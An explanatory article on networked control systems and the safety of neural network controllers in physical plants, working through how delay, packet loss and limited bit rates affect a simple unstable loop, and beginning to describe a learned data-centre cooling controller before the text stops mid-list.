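# Networked control systems and the safety of neural network controllers in physical plants

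## Feedback loops, plant networks and learned controllers

A feedback control system measures what a machine or process is doing, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference. Thermostats, cruise control, refinery columns and the magnets that hold a fusion plasma in place all work this way. Engineers call the machine or process being controlled the plant, whether it is a chemical works or a robot arm. In a networked control system, the measurements or the commands travel as packets over a communication network, which may be a cable shared with other equipment, a factory radio link or the public internet.

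Some of these loops now use a learned controller, whose rule for choosing commands was fitted to data or found by trial and error. If the rule is a neural network, the controller is called a neural network controller. This network computes the commands and is unrelated to the plant network that carries the signals. Using both in one loop makes safety harder to show, because late or missing packets can give the neural network inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the standard methods for showing that a loop tolerates late packets are hard to apply to neural networks. The questions for any particular plant are therefore where the controller runs, what happens when a signal or the neural network's output is wrong, and what evidence of safety exists.

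### The parts of a loop

As an example, a tank holds a few cubic metres of liquid. Cold feed runs in, warm product runs out, and steam passing through a coil heats the contents. The operators want to keep the liquid at 60 °C. Below 50 °C the product thickens and blocks the outlet, and above 75 °C it starts to break down.

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard parts of a control loop. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. The guide comes from NIST, the US standards institute, which began revising it in January with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). A sensor measures the plant, here its temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target, the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, here the steam valve, carries out the command. The temperature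 changes and the sensor measures the change, which closes the loop. Opening the valve on a timer regardless of temperature would be open-loop control, and an operator turning it by hand would be manual control.

The most common controller in industry is the PID controller, which responds to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Suppose the tank is at 57 °C, three degrees below its 60 °C target. The proportional term opens the valve in proportion to those three degrees. On its own, it would leave the tank slightly too cold permanently, because the incoming cold feed means the tank needs steady heat even at 60 °C, and the proportional term adds no extra steam once the error is zero. The accumulated sum removes the remaining error by opening the valve further for as long as any error persists. The rate-of-change term starts to close the valve when the temperature is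 rising fast.

Model predictive control is the more elaborate alternative. A computer uses a model of the tank to optimise a short plan, such as the valve positions for the next half hour. It applies only the first step, then measures again and makes a new plan. Loops can also be nested, as when a temperature loop sets the target for a faster loop that controls steam flow. Stouffer and colleagues give cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for loops in industrial systems.

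### The ideal loop and what a network does to it

Introductory textbooks treat the signals in a feedback loop as instant, continuous and exact. The controller receives the true temperature at every moment, and the valve moves to the commanded position with no lag or rounding. A thermometer wired directly to a valve controller comes close to this ideal, because the tank takes minutes to warm and an electrical signal takes a tiny fraction of a second to arrive.

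Engineers give this up for practical reasons. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) lists the attractions of going wireless: remote operation, less cabling, simpler deployment and more flexibility. Here is what the tank's loop gets in exchange:

- Sampling means that the controller reads the temperature once per control period and holds the valve still until the next update (sample-and-hold), so whatever happens in between goes uncorrected.
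- Delay means that the valve responds to the temperature as it was a while ago, and may go on adding steam after the tank has warmed up.
- Jitter is variation in the delay, which spoils any correction that assumes a constant one.
- Packet loss means that a measurement or command never arrives, and the valve must stay where it is or move to some preset position.
- Coarse numbers come from messages with few digits, which might round the temperature to the nearest degree and hide every smaller change.
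- Shared capacity means that other equipment uses the same channel, so the tank's packets sometimes have to wait their turn.
- Outsiders on the line can read, block or forge signals that once ran along a private wire inside the fence.

*Dynamical Analysis of a Networked Control System* (2014) attributes both delay and loss to congestion among many users of one network, so heavy traffic elsewhere in the plant can worsen both at once. When measurements are lost, the controller works from what *Communication-Aware Synthesis of Safety Controller for Networked Control Systems* (2026) calls "an outdated or inaccurate estimate of the system state". If commands are lost instead, the controller may have the right temperature and compute the right command while the valve acts on an older one.

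*Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design based performance optimization methods in cyber-physical systems* (2025) models all imperfections as bursts of missing or late commands, because one simple description keeps the complexity manageable. This is reasonable because a late command affects a valve in the same way as a lost one until it arrives. The model leaves out data that arrives on time but is wrong, such as a forged or badly rounded temperature reading.

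Another approach, used in *Design of Symbolic Controllers for Networked Control Systems* (2014), is to assume a known maximum delay and a fixed limit on the number of packets lost in a row. Any guarantee built on those assumptions holds for as long as the network stays within the limits. The assumptions are probably acceptable for a slow tank holding a few tonnes of liquid, where half a second of delay hardly matters. How much delay a loop tolerates before it goes unstable depends on the speed of the plant and how strongly the controller reacts, and a balancing robot tolerates far less than a tank.

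Owners also have to decide what the equipment does when it loses its network connection. According to Stouffer and colleagues, industrial systems typically have a fail-safe design, which puts the process into a known safe state after an unexpected fault, and a lost connection can be enough to trigger it. They advise owners to define in advance how much disruption the equipment can tolerate while still running. If the threshold is too tight, the tank shuts down every time the radio link drops briefly.

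### From the steam valve to the head office

A real plant has hundreds of loops, and engineers arrange the equipment in layers, usually following the Purdue model, which numbers the layers from 0 for the plant floor to 5 for business systems. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance published in December 2025 by the US and Australian cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies, matches uses of AI to each level.

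| Level | Equipment | In the tank's plant | AI uses listed by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, steam valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The small industrial computer running the PID loop | Lightweight models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator's screen for the tank and its neighbours | Early signs of equipment trouble |
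| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Production schedule, archive of past temperatures | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Orders, accounts, the steam bill | Business workflows, analysis of exported plant data |

Local controllers do the fast work of regulating the plant. In one layout that Stouffer and colleagues describe, a control centre polls its field sites every 5 or 60 seconds and sends new set points when needed. If the link to the control centre fails, the tank's PID loop can keep using its last set point. This is a large part of why industrial control keeps working through ordinary network problems.

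The layers also help with security. Stouffer and colleagues recommend firewall rules that stop a business computer at Level 4 from communicating directly with anything at Level 2 or below. They also warn that ordinary Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless devices are replacing the proprietary equipment used in older plants, which leaves control systems much less isolated from the outside world.

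A learned controller can go into this structure in three places. The most ambitious is inside the loop, where it computes the valve position itself. The agencies' Level 1 entry does not go that far, but less than a year later a major supplier was selling this kind of control. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) that AI control would be a standard function of its CENTUM system from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that the function runs in the field control station, which also runs the ordinary regulation loops. A wrong output there reaches the valve within one control period.

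Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, found that many research designs for this layer take a milder approach, adding to the PID controller instead of replacing it. In one design, the learned part is trained on a wide variety of simulated processes and then tunes the PID settings for a process it was not trained on. The PID rule still moves the valve, although badly chosen settings can make even a PID loop oscillate.

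A learned controller can also choose the targets for the PID loop. If steam is cheap at night, it might raise the set point to 66 °C before the price goes up, then let the tank cool through the morning. Bloor and colleagues point out that the controller needs to learn a sequence of decisions only when prices and the plant change at similar speeds. If the plant settles much faster than prices move, a series of separate optimisations is enough. This arrangement has a safety advantage because an engineer can restrict the targets the PID loop receives to, say, 55 to 68 °C. The temperature itself can still overshoot and leave that range.

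The third place for an AI system is beside the loop, where it gives advice that an operator accepts or ignores. CISA and ASD's ACSC clearly prefer this. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them, and to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also favour sending data out of the plant network without giving the AI system persistent access to it. A strictly one-way connection leaves the AI no path to the valve, so a person has to relay its advice to the plant network.

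Human approval works for a tank, where someone can review a new setting every ten minutes, but not for a loop that updates every few milliseconds. Stouffer and colleagues name timing as a reason for having automatic controllers. The agencies also warn that operators who rely on advice may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which they will need when it fails.

### Why anyone wants one, and how they make it

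The heated tank does not need a learned controller, because PID controllers are cheap and well understood, and they work well on tanks like this one. Learned controllers are mainly useful for plants that older methods control poorly.

PID control depends on good tuning, which Bloor and colleagues describe as a challenge for complex systems and for systems that change over time. Model predictive control needs a model that may be slow and expensive to build, and an optimisation that must finish within every control period. A distillation column, for example, can have hundreds of state variables. Everett (2021) adds in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that classical methods were never designed for some inputs, such as camera images. Work on neural networks in control goes back to the 1960s, and Everett credits its revival to faster hardware, open-source software, large datasets and better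 algorithms. None of this makes learning the default choice. Where a detailed model exists, Bloor and colleagues list model predictive control among the available solutions, and CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to check whether an established technique meets the need before they buy something more complex.

The most direct way to make a learned controller is imitation. An engineer collects thousands of examples of what an expert did in each situation and trains a neural network to reproduce those choices. The expert may be a skilled operator or a model predictive controller that gives good answers too slowly, in which case the neural network serves as a fast approximation. Bloor and colleagues describe a related method, inverse reinforcement learning, which one group used to infer an operating policy for a crystallisation process from an expert predictive controller. Plain imitation provides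 few examples of how to recover from abnormal conditions, because a good expert rarely lets them develop. If the examples all lie between 58 and 62 °C, a small error by the neural network can push the tank to 64 °C, where it has no training data and its next error may be larger.

Reinforcement learning does not need an expert. The controller starts with more or less arbitrary commands, usually in a simulator, and a numerical reward scores the results. For the tank, the reward might fall with every degree of error and every kilogram of steam, and fall steeply above 75 °C. Over many simulated days, the training algorithm adjusts the rule towards commands that bring more reward in the long run. Bloor and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of temperatures and concentrations. In their example, choosing "high coolant" moves the process from medium to low temperature nine times in ten and otherwise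 leaves it where it was. Because no command is certain to work, the controller has to learn a response for every square of the grid.

In a simulator, the controller can overheat the tank ten thousand times without damaging anything. But Everett cites a run of studies in which small uncertainties that were absent from training substantially degraded learned controllers, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. For example, a controller trained in a simulator where every packet arrives on time has not learned to handle late or lost packets. The survey by Bloor and colleagues includes two projects that offer partial remedies. One gave the controller a history of recent data to cope with delays in a polymerisation process. The other, on bioprocesses, trained the controller first on an approximate model and then on the true process. This controller outperformed a nonlinear predictive controller,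 but training on the true process risks damaging the plant.

The remaining source is the plant's own records. Many plants have years of temperatures and valve positions in an archive, and an algorithm can look for the decisions that turned out best without trying anything new. This avoids both the simulator and the dangerous experiments, but the records have gaps. A well-run tank spends nearly all its time near 60 °C, so the archive has almost nothing on what happens at 74. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in the archive. The old controller opened the steam valve whenever the tank was cold, so a careless fit will associate open valves with low temperatures. CISA and ASD's ACSC mention the difficulty of capturing safety-related edge cases in plant data, and warn that a model can become less accurate as the process changes. In practice, engineers combine the methods, since they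 also use records to build and correct the simulator.

### Four things people call "safe"

CISA and ASD's ACSC define safety as functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Everett's tutorial is largely about proving that a system avoids dangerous regions of its state space. Both meanings of safety are common, and a controller can meet one without meeting the other.

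A control loop is stable if the plant returns to its target, or stays near it, after a disturbance. If a slug of cold feed drops the tank to 53 °C, a stable loop brings it back to its 60 °C target. A proof of stability does not rule out the temperature reaching 78 °C on the way and ruining the batch. Learned controllers are not automatically stable. Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently address stability guarantees, or settling at the set point without leftover error.

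Safety, in the sense used here, is a different requirement. It means never leaving the safe set, which contains all acceptable states. For the tank, these are the states with a temperature between 50 and 75 °C and enough liquid to cover the coil. A tank that swings between 52 and 73 °C forever meets the requirement if the coil stays covered, although its operators would find the swings unacceptable. A proof of safety must cover every permitted starting state and every disturbance up to a stated size. The proof applies to a model, and Everett warns that the models used for design usually differ from the system in service. If the model doesn't include packet loss, the proof doesn't guarantee safety when packets are lost.

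Many results instead guarantee a low probability of failure. Bloor and colleagues require the state to be acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ at each time step. With a δ of 0.001 and a control period of one second, a day has 86,400 steps, so the limit allows an average of about 86 seconds a day outside the safe set. A tank that stays within its limits for 999 days and overheats for the whole of the thousandth also meets the requirement, if nobody can tell in advance which day that will be. Bloor and colleagues add that a common framework for constrained reinforcement learning enforces limits only on average, which they consider typically insufficient for engineering systems. Industrial standards also group tolerated failure rates into four bands, called safety integrity levels, but these apply to a specific safety function and not to a controller's general behaviour.

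A separate protection system usually performs that safety function. On the tank, it could be a second thermometer, a simple logic unit and a second steam valve that shuts at 75 °C whatever the main controller commands. Stouffer and colleagues call this a safety instrumented system and explain that it is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls cannot disable it. In older plants, the two systems were not connected. Some newer designs let them communicate or put both into one device, which is convenient but makes them less separate.

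A protection system of this kind is the best reason for allowing a learned controller to run a real tank, because it works even if nobody understands the neural network. If the controller goes wrong, the plant loses a batch and some production time. But the plant must have a safe state to shut down into, which for a tank means turning the steam off and letting the contents cool. Everett's examples of systems that need guarantees include passenger aircraft and surgical robots, which can't simply stop in the middle of a flight or an operation.

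## What delay, lost packets and limited data do to one simple loop

The heated tank is a forgiving plant. If its controller disappears, the liquid drifts towards a temperature set by the feed and the steam, and stays there. Delay and packet loss do more damage to plants that run away from the target by themselves, such as a balancing robot, or a reactor whose contents release more heat the hotter they get. The simplest plant of this kind has one number for its state and one for its command:

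x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k)

Here x(k) is the distance from the target at the k-th measurement, u(k) is the command, and a is the factor by which the distance grows in each control period without control. With a = 1.2, a distance of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and doubles in just under four periods, or less than 0.4 seconds at ten measurements a second. The controller uses the rule u = −K·x, where the gain K sets how strongly it reacts.

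### How delay shrinks the choice of gains

Without delay, the rule gives x(k+1) = (1.2 − K)·x(k). The deviation shrinks when 1.2 − K lies between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for any gain between 0.2 and 2.2. With a lower gain, the correction is smaller than the plant's own growth, and with a higher gain, the controller overshoots by more than the deviation it was correcting. At K = 1.2, the deviation falls to zero in one step.

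Now suppose each measurement takes one period to produce a command. The controller acts on x(k−1), and the loop becomes

x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) − K·x(k−1)

Such a loop has solutions in which each state is z times the one before, where z² − 1.2z + K = 0. The loop is stable if both roots of this equation have size below 1. Setting z = 1 gives the lower limit, K = 0.2. At higher gains the roots are a complex pair, so the state oscillates. Their product is K, so each has size √K, and the upper limit is K = 1. With two periods of delay, the equation becomes z³ − 1.2z² + K = 0. Its largest roots reach size 1 when K² + 1.2K = 1, so the upper limit falls to about 0.57. The same method gives the limits for longer delays.

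| Delay in control periods | Gains that keep the loop stable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to about 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to about 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to about 0.27 |
| 5 | None |

At ten measurements a second, half a second of delay is enough to defeat every controller of this form.

The table also shows how a learned controller can go wrong. Suppose reinforcement learning chooses K in a simulator without delay, and the reward depends only on the distance from the target. The best choice is K = 1.2, which reaches the target in one step. With one period of delay, this gain is outside the stable range. The size of z is √1.2, about 1.095, so the swings grow by about 9.5% per step. Starting from a deviation of 1 after a period at rest, the state goes to 1.2, 0.24, −1.15, −1.67, −0.62, 1.26 and 2.26. With two periods of delay, the swings grow by about 24% per step, which is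 worse than the 20% growth with the controller switched off.

The training results would show no sign of a problem, because the controller was optimal for the loop it was trained on. If the simulator had included one period of delay, the gain that removes deviations fastest would have been 0.36. Even without delay in the simulator, a reward that mostly penalised large commands would have led to nearly the same gain, about 0.37, and the controller would have tolerated two periods of delay with a comfortable margin. Engineers who tune by hand often leave such a margin on purpose, but a training algorithm leaves one only if the reward or the simulator favours it.

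### Why a delay that varies can be worse

A loop that is stable with no delay and with a constant delay of one period can still be unstable when the delay switches between the two. With K = 0.98, the deviation falls by 78% per step without delay and by about 1% per step with a constant delay of one period. But if the age of the measurement follows a repeating pattern of zero, one and one period, a deviation of 1 becomes 0.22, then −0.72, then −1.07. Every three steps, the deviation changes sign and grows in size by about 7.5%.

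The controller acts twice on the same measurement. The fresh reading produces a strong correction that removes most of the deviation. The next reading is late, so the controller repeats the correction even though little deviation remains. The loop remains stable under this pattern for gains below about 0.94, so the harm is limited here, but checking each constant delay separately would have missed it. Louisell (2001), in *Delay differential systems with time-varying delay*, gave an example of a continuous-time system that is stable at every constant delay within a range, but whose state grows without limit when the delay varies within that range.

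The usual remedy is to make the delay constant again. The sensor time-stamps every measurement, and a buffer holds early arrivals until they reach an agreed age. With a buffer of one period, the loop with K = 0.98 is stable. However, every measurement is now as late as the latest one the buffer allows for, and the table shows the effect of extra delay. The clocks at both ends also have to agree, and the designer has to choose an age limit long enough that few packets miss it but short enough to leave a useful range of gains that keep the loop stable.

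Another option is to leave the delay irregular and prove that the loop tolerates it. Liu, Selivanov and Fridman (2019), in *Survey on Time-delay Approach to Networked Control*, review a method that treats sampling itself as a varying delay. Between updates, the measurement behind the current command gets older, so the delay grows steadily, then drops when a new command takes effect. If a packet is lost, the delay grows for longer. The method therefore represents sampling, network delay and packet loss as a single delay, with an upper limit that the designer has to know or assume.

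### Losing commands

A packet that misses its deadline is as good as lost. Suppose the network loses each command with probability p, independently of the others, and the actuator applies u = 0 when nothing arrives. Let the gain be K = a, and let a random disturbance with mean square σ² hit the plant in every period. An arriving command cancels the whole deviation and leaves only the newest disturbance. A lost one lets the deviation grow by the factor a. If M(k) is the mean square of the state, then

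M(k+1) = p·a²·M(k) + σ²

The mean square stays bounded only if p·a² is below 1, so the loop tolerates loss rates below about 69% for a = 1.2 and below 25% for a = 2. A loop can meet this condition and still be useless, because the mean square settles at σ²/(1 − p·a²). With a = 1.2, that is 1.17σ² at 10% loss and about 156σ² at 69%.

Even when the loss rate is far below the limit, a bounded mean square does not guarantee that the plant stays in the safe set. At ten samples a second, the controller sends 864,000 commands a day. With 10% loss, the probability that one packet arrives and the next five are lost is 0.9 × 0.1⁵, so a run of five or more losses begins about eight times a day. Five losses multiply the state by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. If the state is 1 when the run begins and the safe set ends at 2, the plant leaves the safe set, although this barely changes the average. A run of eight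 or more losses happens about once every four months and multiplies the state by at least 4.3. For a = 2, five losses would multiply the state by 32.

These figures assume independent losses, but real radio links tend to fail in bursts, for instance while a truck is parked in front of the antenna. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, use a Gilbert–Elliott channel, a standard model in which the link switches at random between good and bad conditions. In a simple version, suppose 10% of packets are still lost overall, but each loss is followed by another half of the time. Runs of five or more losses then rise from eight a day to about 2,700. The stability condition also changes. With K = a, each command that arrives removes the effect of the past state, so stability depends on the probability that one loss follows another, which can't be found from the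 average loss rate on a datasheet. That probability times a² must be below 1.

During a loss, the actuator could hold the last command instead of applying zero. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two for linear plants, judging each by the sum of squared deviations and squared commands. He found that neither is better in general, even for plants with a single state. Holding works badly for the plant here with K = 1.2. The command −1.2 brings a deviation of 1 to zero, and applying it again pushes the state to −1.2. Holding works better for a steam valve on a heated tank. The tank always needs some steam, so closing the valve at every lost packet would disturb the temperature far more than leaving it where it is. The choice matters much less if zero means the valve's usual position rather than a closed valve.

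### Losing measurements

Packet losses between the sensor and the controller involve nearly the same arithmetic. A controller that misses a measurement can estimate the state from its model, but the estimate becomes less certain with every miss. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each noisy measurement, weighting each by its reliability.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, asked how many measurements such a filter needs. In their model, each measurement arrives independently with probability λ. When one is lost, the filter uses the model to carry its last estimate forward, and its error variance is multiplied by a² and increased by the new disturbance. They proved that the average error variance stays finite above a critical arrival rate and grows without limit at or below it. For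 a plant with one state, the critical rate is 1 − 1/a², which is 31% for a = 1.2 and 75% for a = 2. These limits are the same as for lost commands, because the state in that case and the estimation error in this one both grow by a factor of a at each step until a packet gets through.

Their example has a = −1.25, which gives a critical rate of 36%. In their simulations, the estimate remained usable when 40% of measurements arrived, but the error grew dramatically when only 30% did.

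The result describes an average over all possible loss histories, so a plant that passes the test can still go through a long blackout. It also requires a correct linear model. For plants with several states, Sinopoli and colleagues could in general give only upper and lower bounds on the critical rate. The lower bound is 1 − 1/α², where α is the growth factor of the fastest-growing part of the plant. The two bounds agree in some cases, such as when only one part of the plant is unstable.

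Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, later worked out the exact limit. The gap comes from plants whose oscillations line up with the sampling, so that regular measurements partly repeat the same information. They fix this by measuring at slightly random times. The tolerable loss rate then depends only on the fastest growth and is almost surely 1/α². Irregular timing helps here, unlike the unexpected delay that did harm, because the sensor introduces it deliberately and the estimator knows when each measurement was taken.

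### How few bits are enough

Suppose that every packet arrives at once but carries very little. The controller knows that the state lies somewhere in an interval of a certain length. After one period, the plant has stretched the interval by the factor a. A message of R bits can pick out one of 2^R pieces, which shortens it by the factor 2^R. The controller gains on the plant only if 2^R is larger than a, so it needs

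R > log₂|a| bits per sample

This is the data-rate theorem. Several groups arrived at versions of it around 2000, among them Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter at MIT and Girish Nair and Robin Evans in Melbourne. The limit applies to every possible controller and every way of coding the messages. Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, give a version for plants with several states, which adds up the logarithms for all the unstable parts. They note that R only needs to exceed the limit as a long-term average. For a = 1.2 the limit is 0.26 bits per sample, so one bit every third sample is enough, because the interval grows by a factor of 1.2³, about 1.73, over three samples and the bit halves it.

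*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme that uses one bit per sample and works for any a from 1 up to, but not including, 2. If no disturbance is larger than B, the sensor sends only the sign of the state. The sensor and controller both track a limit C on how far the state can be from zero, and the controller applies a push of (a/2)·C towards zero. The new limit is (a/2)·C + B. With a = 1.2, B = 1 and a starting limit of 10, the first push has size 6 and the limit falls from 10 to 7, 5.2, 4.1 and eventually towards 2.5. No one-bit scheme can guarantee a smaller final limit. With a = 1.9 and the same B, the final limit is 20, so when a is close to 2 the state stays bounded but may be far from zero.

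The scheme fails if the disturbances have no fixed maximum. A single large enough disturbance puts the state outside the limit, where the controller's pushes are too small to stop it from growing. Kostina and colleagues therefore have the sensor occasionally use a bit to report whether the state is still inside the limit. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and the limit grows rapidly until it contains the state again. They proved that this works with one bit per sample even for disturbances of unlimited size, as long as very large ones are rare enough. Their proof extends to a constant delay and to a network that loses a small fraction of messages.

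Very few plant networks run near this limit. The plant above needs fewer than three bits a second at ten samples a second, and the smallest Ethernet frame can carry 368 bits of data. How often packets arrive usually matters more than how much data each can hold. Coarse rounding is a more common problem, as with the thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree. A common approximation treats rounding in steps of δ as random noise with variance δ²/12, which gives a typical error of about 0.3 °C for one-degree steps. Gupta and Murray warn that the approximation breaks down at low data rates. The real rounding error depends on the state and can produce chaotic motion that the noise model leaves out.

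Researchers have mostly studied delay, lost packets and limited data separately. *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (2007) observed that no unified treatment existed, so researchers worked on simplified channels that highlight one aspect at a time. A real network combines all three, and a loop that stays just within each separate limit is not guaranteed to tolerate them together.

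### Predicting the present from an old measurement

If the delay is known, a controller can estimate the plant's current output. Otto J. M. Smith introduced the idea in 1957, and engineers still use the Smith predictor on processes with long delays. The controller runs a model of the plant without the delay and acts on the model's current output instead of waiting for the measurement. When the delayed measurement arrives, the controller compares it with an equally delayed copy of the model's output and corrects for the difference.

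Smith's arrangement suits plants that settle by themselves. On an unstable plant, small differences between the plant and a freely running model keep growing, so each prediction has to start from the latest measurement. With one period of delay, the controller for the plant here has x(k−1) and has stored the command it sent, so it can estimate x(k) as 1.2·x(k−1) + u(k−1). Applying the gain from the delay-free simulator, K = 1.2, to this estimate takes the state to zero again, as if there were no delay.

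Prediction cannot account for the disturbance that hits the plant after the measurement. With one period of delay, this disturbance grows by a factor of 1.2 before the controller can respond, so the mean square of the state rises from σ² to 2.44σ². With two periods of delay, it rises to 4.5σ².

The method also depends on the right model and the right delay. In this example, the loop tolerates model errors much better than delay errors. It would remain stable if the true growth factor were 1.3 instead of 1.2. But if the controller treats measurements that are two periods old as one period old, the state changes sign and grows by about 54% at every step. With the same gain and two periods of delay, the ordinary controller's state grew by only 24% per step. Time stamps guard against this mistake because they let the controller predict over the actual age of each measurement.

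Lost commands can also make the controller's predictions wrong. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei, 2025) studies a predictive controller whose measurements and commands can both be lost at random. The controller predicts the plant's state from the last measurement and the commands it has sent, and falls back on its own model when a measurement is missing. The actuator holds its last command if no new one arrives. The controller receives no acknowledgements, so it computes its prediction as though every command had arrived. After a loss, the prediction includes the effect of a command the plant never received. Acknowledgements would remove this error but add traffic, and they can get lost too.

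A learned controller can pick up some of this by itself if its inputs include recent commands and measurements, as in the polymerisation project that Bloor and colleagues describe. But it may not predict correctly at delays missing from its training. The root calculations above can't show whether it will, because a neural network has no single gain K. Proofs for neural controllers under these faults need other methods.

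### Sending a plan instead of one command

Packets usually have space to spare, so a controller can send several future commands in each one. The actuator stores the commands and applies them in order until a newer packet replaces them. This method, called packetised control, works well with model predictive control, which already computes a sequence of future commands.

With a smaller gain of K = 0.5 and a starting deviation of 1, the controller predicts that the state will go to 0.7 and then 0.49, so it sends the commands −0.5, −0.35 and −0.245 in one packet. If the next two packets are lost, the stored commands bring the state to 0.34, the same value as if the packets had arrived. With u = 0 during the losses, the state would have risen back to 1.01.

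*Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* gives a rule for choosing how many commands to put in each packet. If each packet is lost with probability p, the chance of at least one run of h losses in T steps is at most about T·p^h. The designer picks the smallest h that brings this bound below a chosen tolerance. With 10% loss, ten samples a second and a tolerated 1% chance of running out of commands in a day, each packet needs eight commands. If the commands run out, the actuator repeats the last one.

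The paper also calculates how likely the plant is to remain safe. It combines a buffer with a barrier function, which here is a function of the plant's state, its recent history and the buffer's contents that takes high values wherever the plant is unsafe. The method covers plants with polynomial equations, and the controllers it produces are polynomials too. Three simulated plants had a measurement delay of two periods and loses of 1.5 to 4% of command packets:

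| Simulated plant | Commands lost | Commands per packet | Steps covered | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.5% | 2 | 200 | 93% |
| Jet engine compressor | 4% | 3 | 100 | 90% |
| Academic example | 3% | 3 | 200 | 93% |

In 100,000 simulated runs of each, at least 99% stayed safe, so the guarantees are conservative. They also cover only 200 steps, or 20 seconds at ten samples a second. The proven bound on the risk rises with every step. With the paper's figures for the jet engine, it reaches 100% after about 1,500 steps, or two and a half minutes, so it gives an operator no assurance for a whole shift.

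The method requires that measurements arrive with a constant delay and that only command packets are lost, each independently. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* defends treating the two links differently by arguing that sensors are often near the base station and actuators farther away. This may be reasonable for some sites, but bursts of losses like those in the Gilbert–Elliott model, or an attacker who chose which packets to drop, would empty the buffer much more often than the rule predicts.

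A longer plan also has a more basic limit. The stored commands correct only the deviation that was known when they were sent. A disturbance that arrives during a run of losses still grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, so the 69% limit does not change. With K = 1.2, the plan is one large command followed by zeros, because the first command is meant to remove the whole deviation. Packetised control then does exactly the same as applying u = 0 when packets are lost.

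### Sending only when something has changed

The remaining remedy is to send fewer packets. Congestion causes much of the delay and loss, so the packets a loop still sends may be delayed or lost less often. In event-triggered control, the sensor keeps measuring but transmits only when the state has changed by more than a set amount. According to *Survey of Recent Progress in Networked Control Systems*, this saves energy and communication. The energy saving matters most for wireless sensors that run on batteries.

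For the plant with a = 1.2 and K = 1.2, suppose the sensor sends nothing until the deviation exceeds 1, with u = 0 in the meantime. A leftover deviation of 0.1 takes 13 periods to reach that threshold, so the loop sends about one packet where it used to send 13. However, the deviation now regularly grows to about 1.07 before the controller corrects it. The controller also has less margin when something fails. If that one packet is lost, the deviation is already large and keeps growing, whereas a loop that sends every period would have corrected it much earlier. The sensor can repeat the message until it gets an acknowledgement, which adds little traffic because messages are rare.

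The threshold also has to fit the data limit. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) treats event triggering and limited data together, because a sensor that waits for an event may have more to report than the channel can carry at once. It calculates the number of bits needed with no disturbances and instant delivery, and notes that real conditions can only raise that number.

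An event-triggered loop also makes a dead radio hard to detect, because it looks exactly like a plant that is behaving well. Ten missing packets in a row mean that the link has failed if the loop transmits every period, but ten silent periods are normal in an event-triggered loop. Designers can add a regular "still here" message, though this adds back some of the traffic they saved. A broken link can then go unnoticed for as long as the longest gap between these messages, and in this plant one second with a broken link multiplies a deviation by six.

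## Controllers run from a distance: data-centre cooling and a 5G trial

A controller in the cloud has far more computing power than one beside the plant, but every measurement and command has to cross a network. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how fast the plant changes. Data-centre cooling changes slowly, and by 2018 Google was running it at several sites with a learned controller in the cloud. In 2021 and 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the Japanese mobile operator NTT DOCOMO tried the same arrangement on a loop that updated up to five times a second.

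### One cycle of the cooling controller

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Chilled water carries the heat away, machines called chillers cool the water again, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The equipment's settings affect the energy bill. Running the towers harder, for example, uses more fan power but can save even more power at the chillers.

Google and its AI lab DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that only recommended settings. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned new practices from it but found the recommendations too much work to carry out by hand. Google then let the system apply the settings itself.

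Most of the published detail comes from a later version. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to chiller plants at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. They worked with Trane, a supplier of building control systems, and called their controller BCOOLER. Both versions ran once every five minutes. In BCOOLER, a cycle went like this:

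1. The controller takes a snapshot of the plant. Google's version read thousands of sensors, while BCOOLER used 50 of the 176 available measurements and filled short gaps with recent values.
2. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers. It leaves out every combination that breaks one of 59 fixed limits on the settings.
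3. Ten neural networks predict what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes. They estimate the energy use and the highest or lowest value of 24 measurements that have limits of their own.
4. The controller discards combinations that it expects to break any of those 24 limits.
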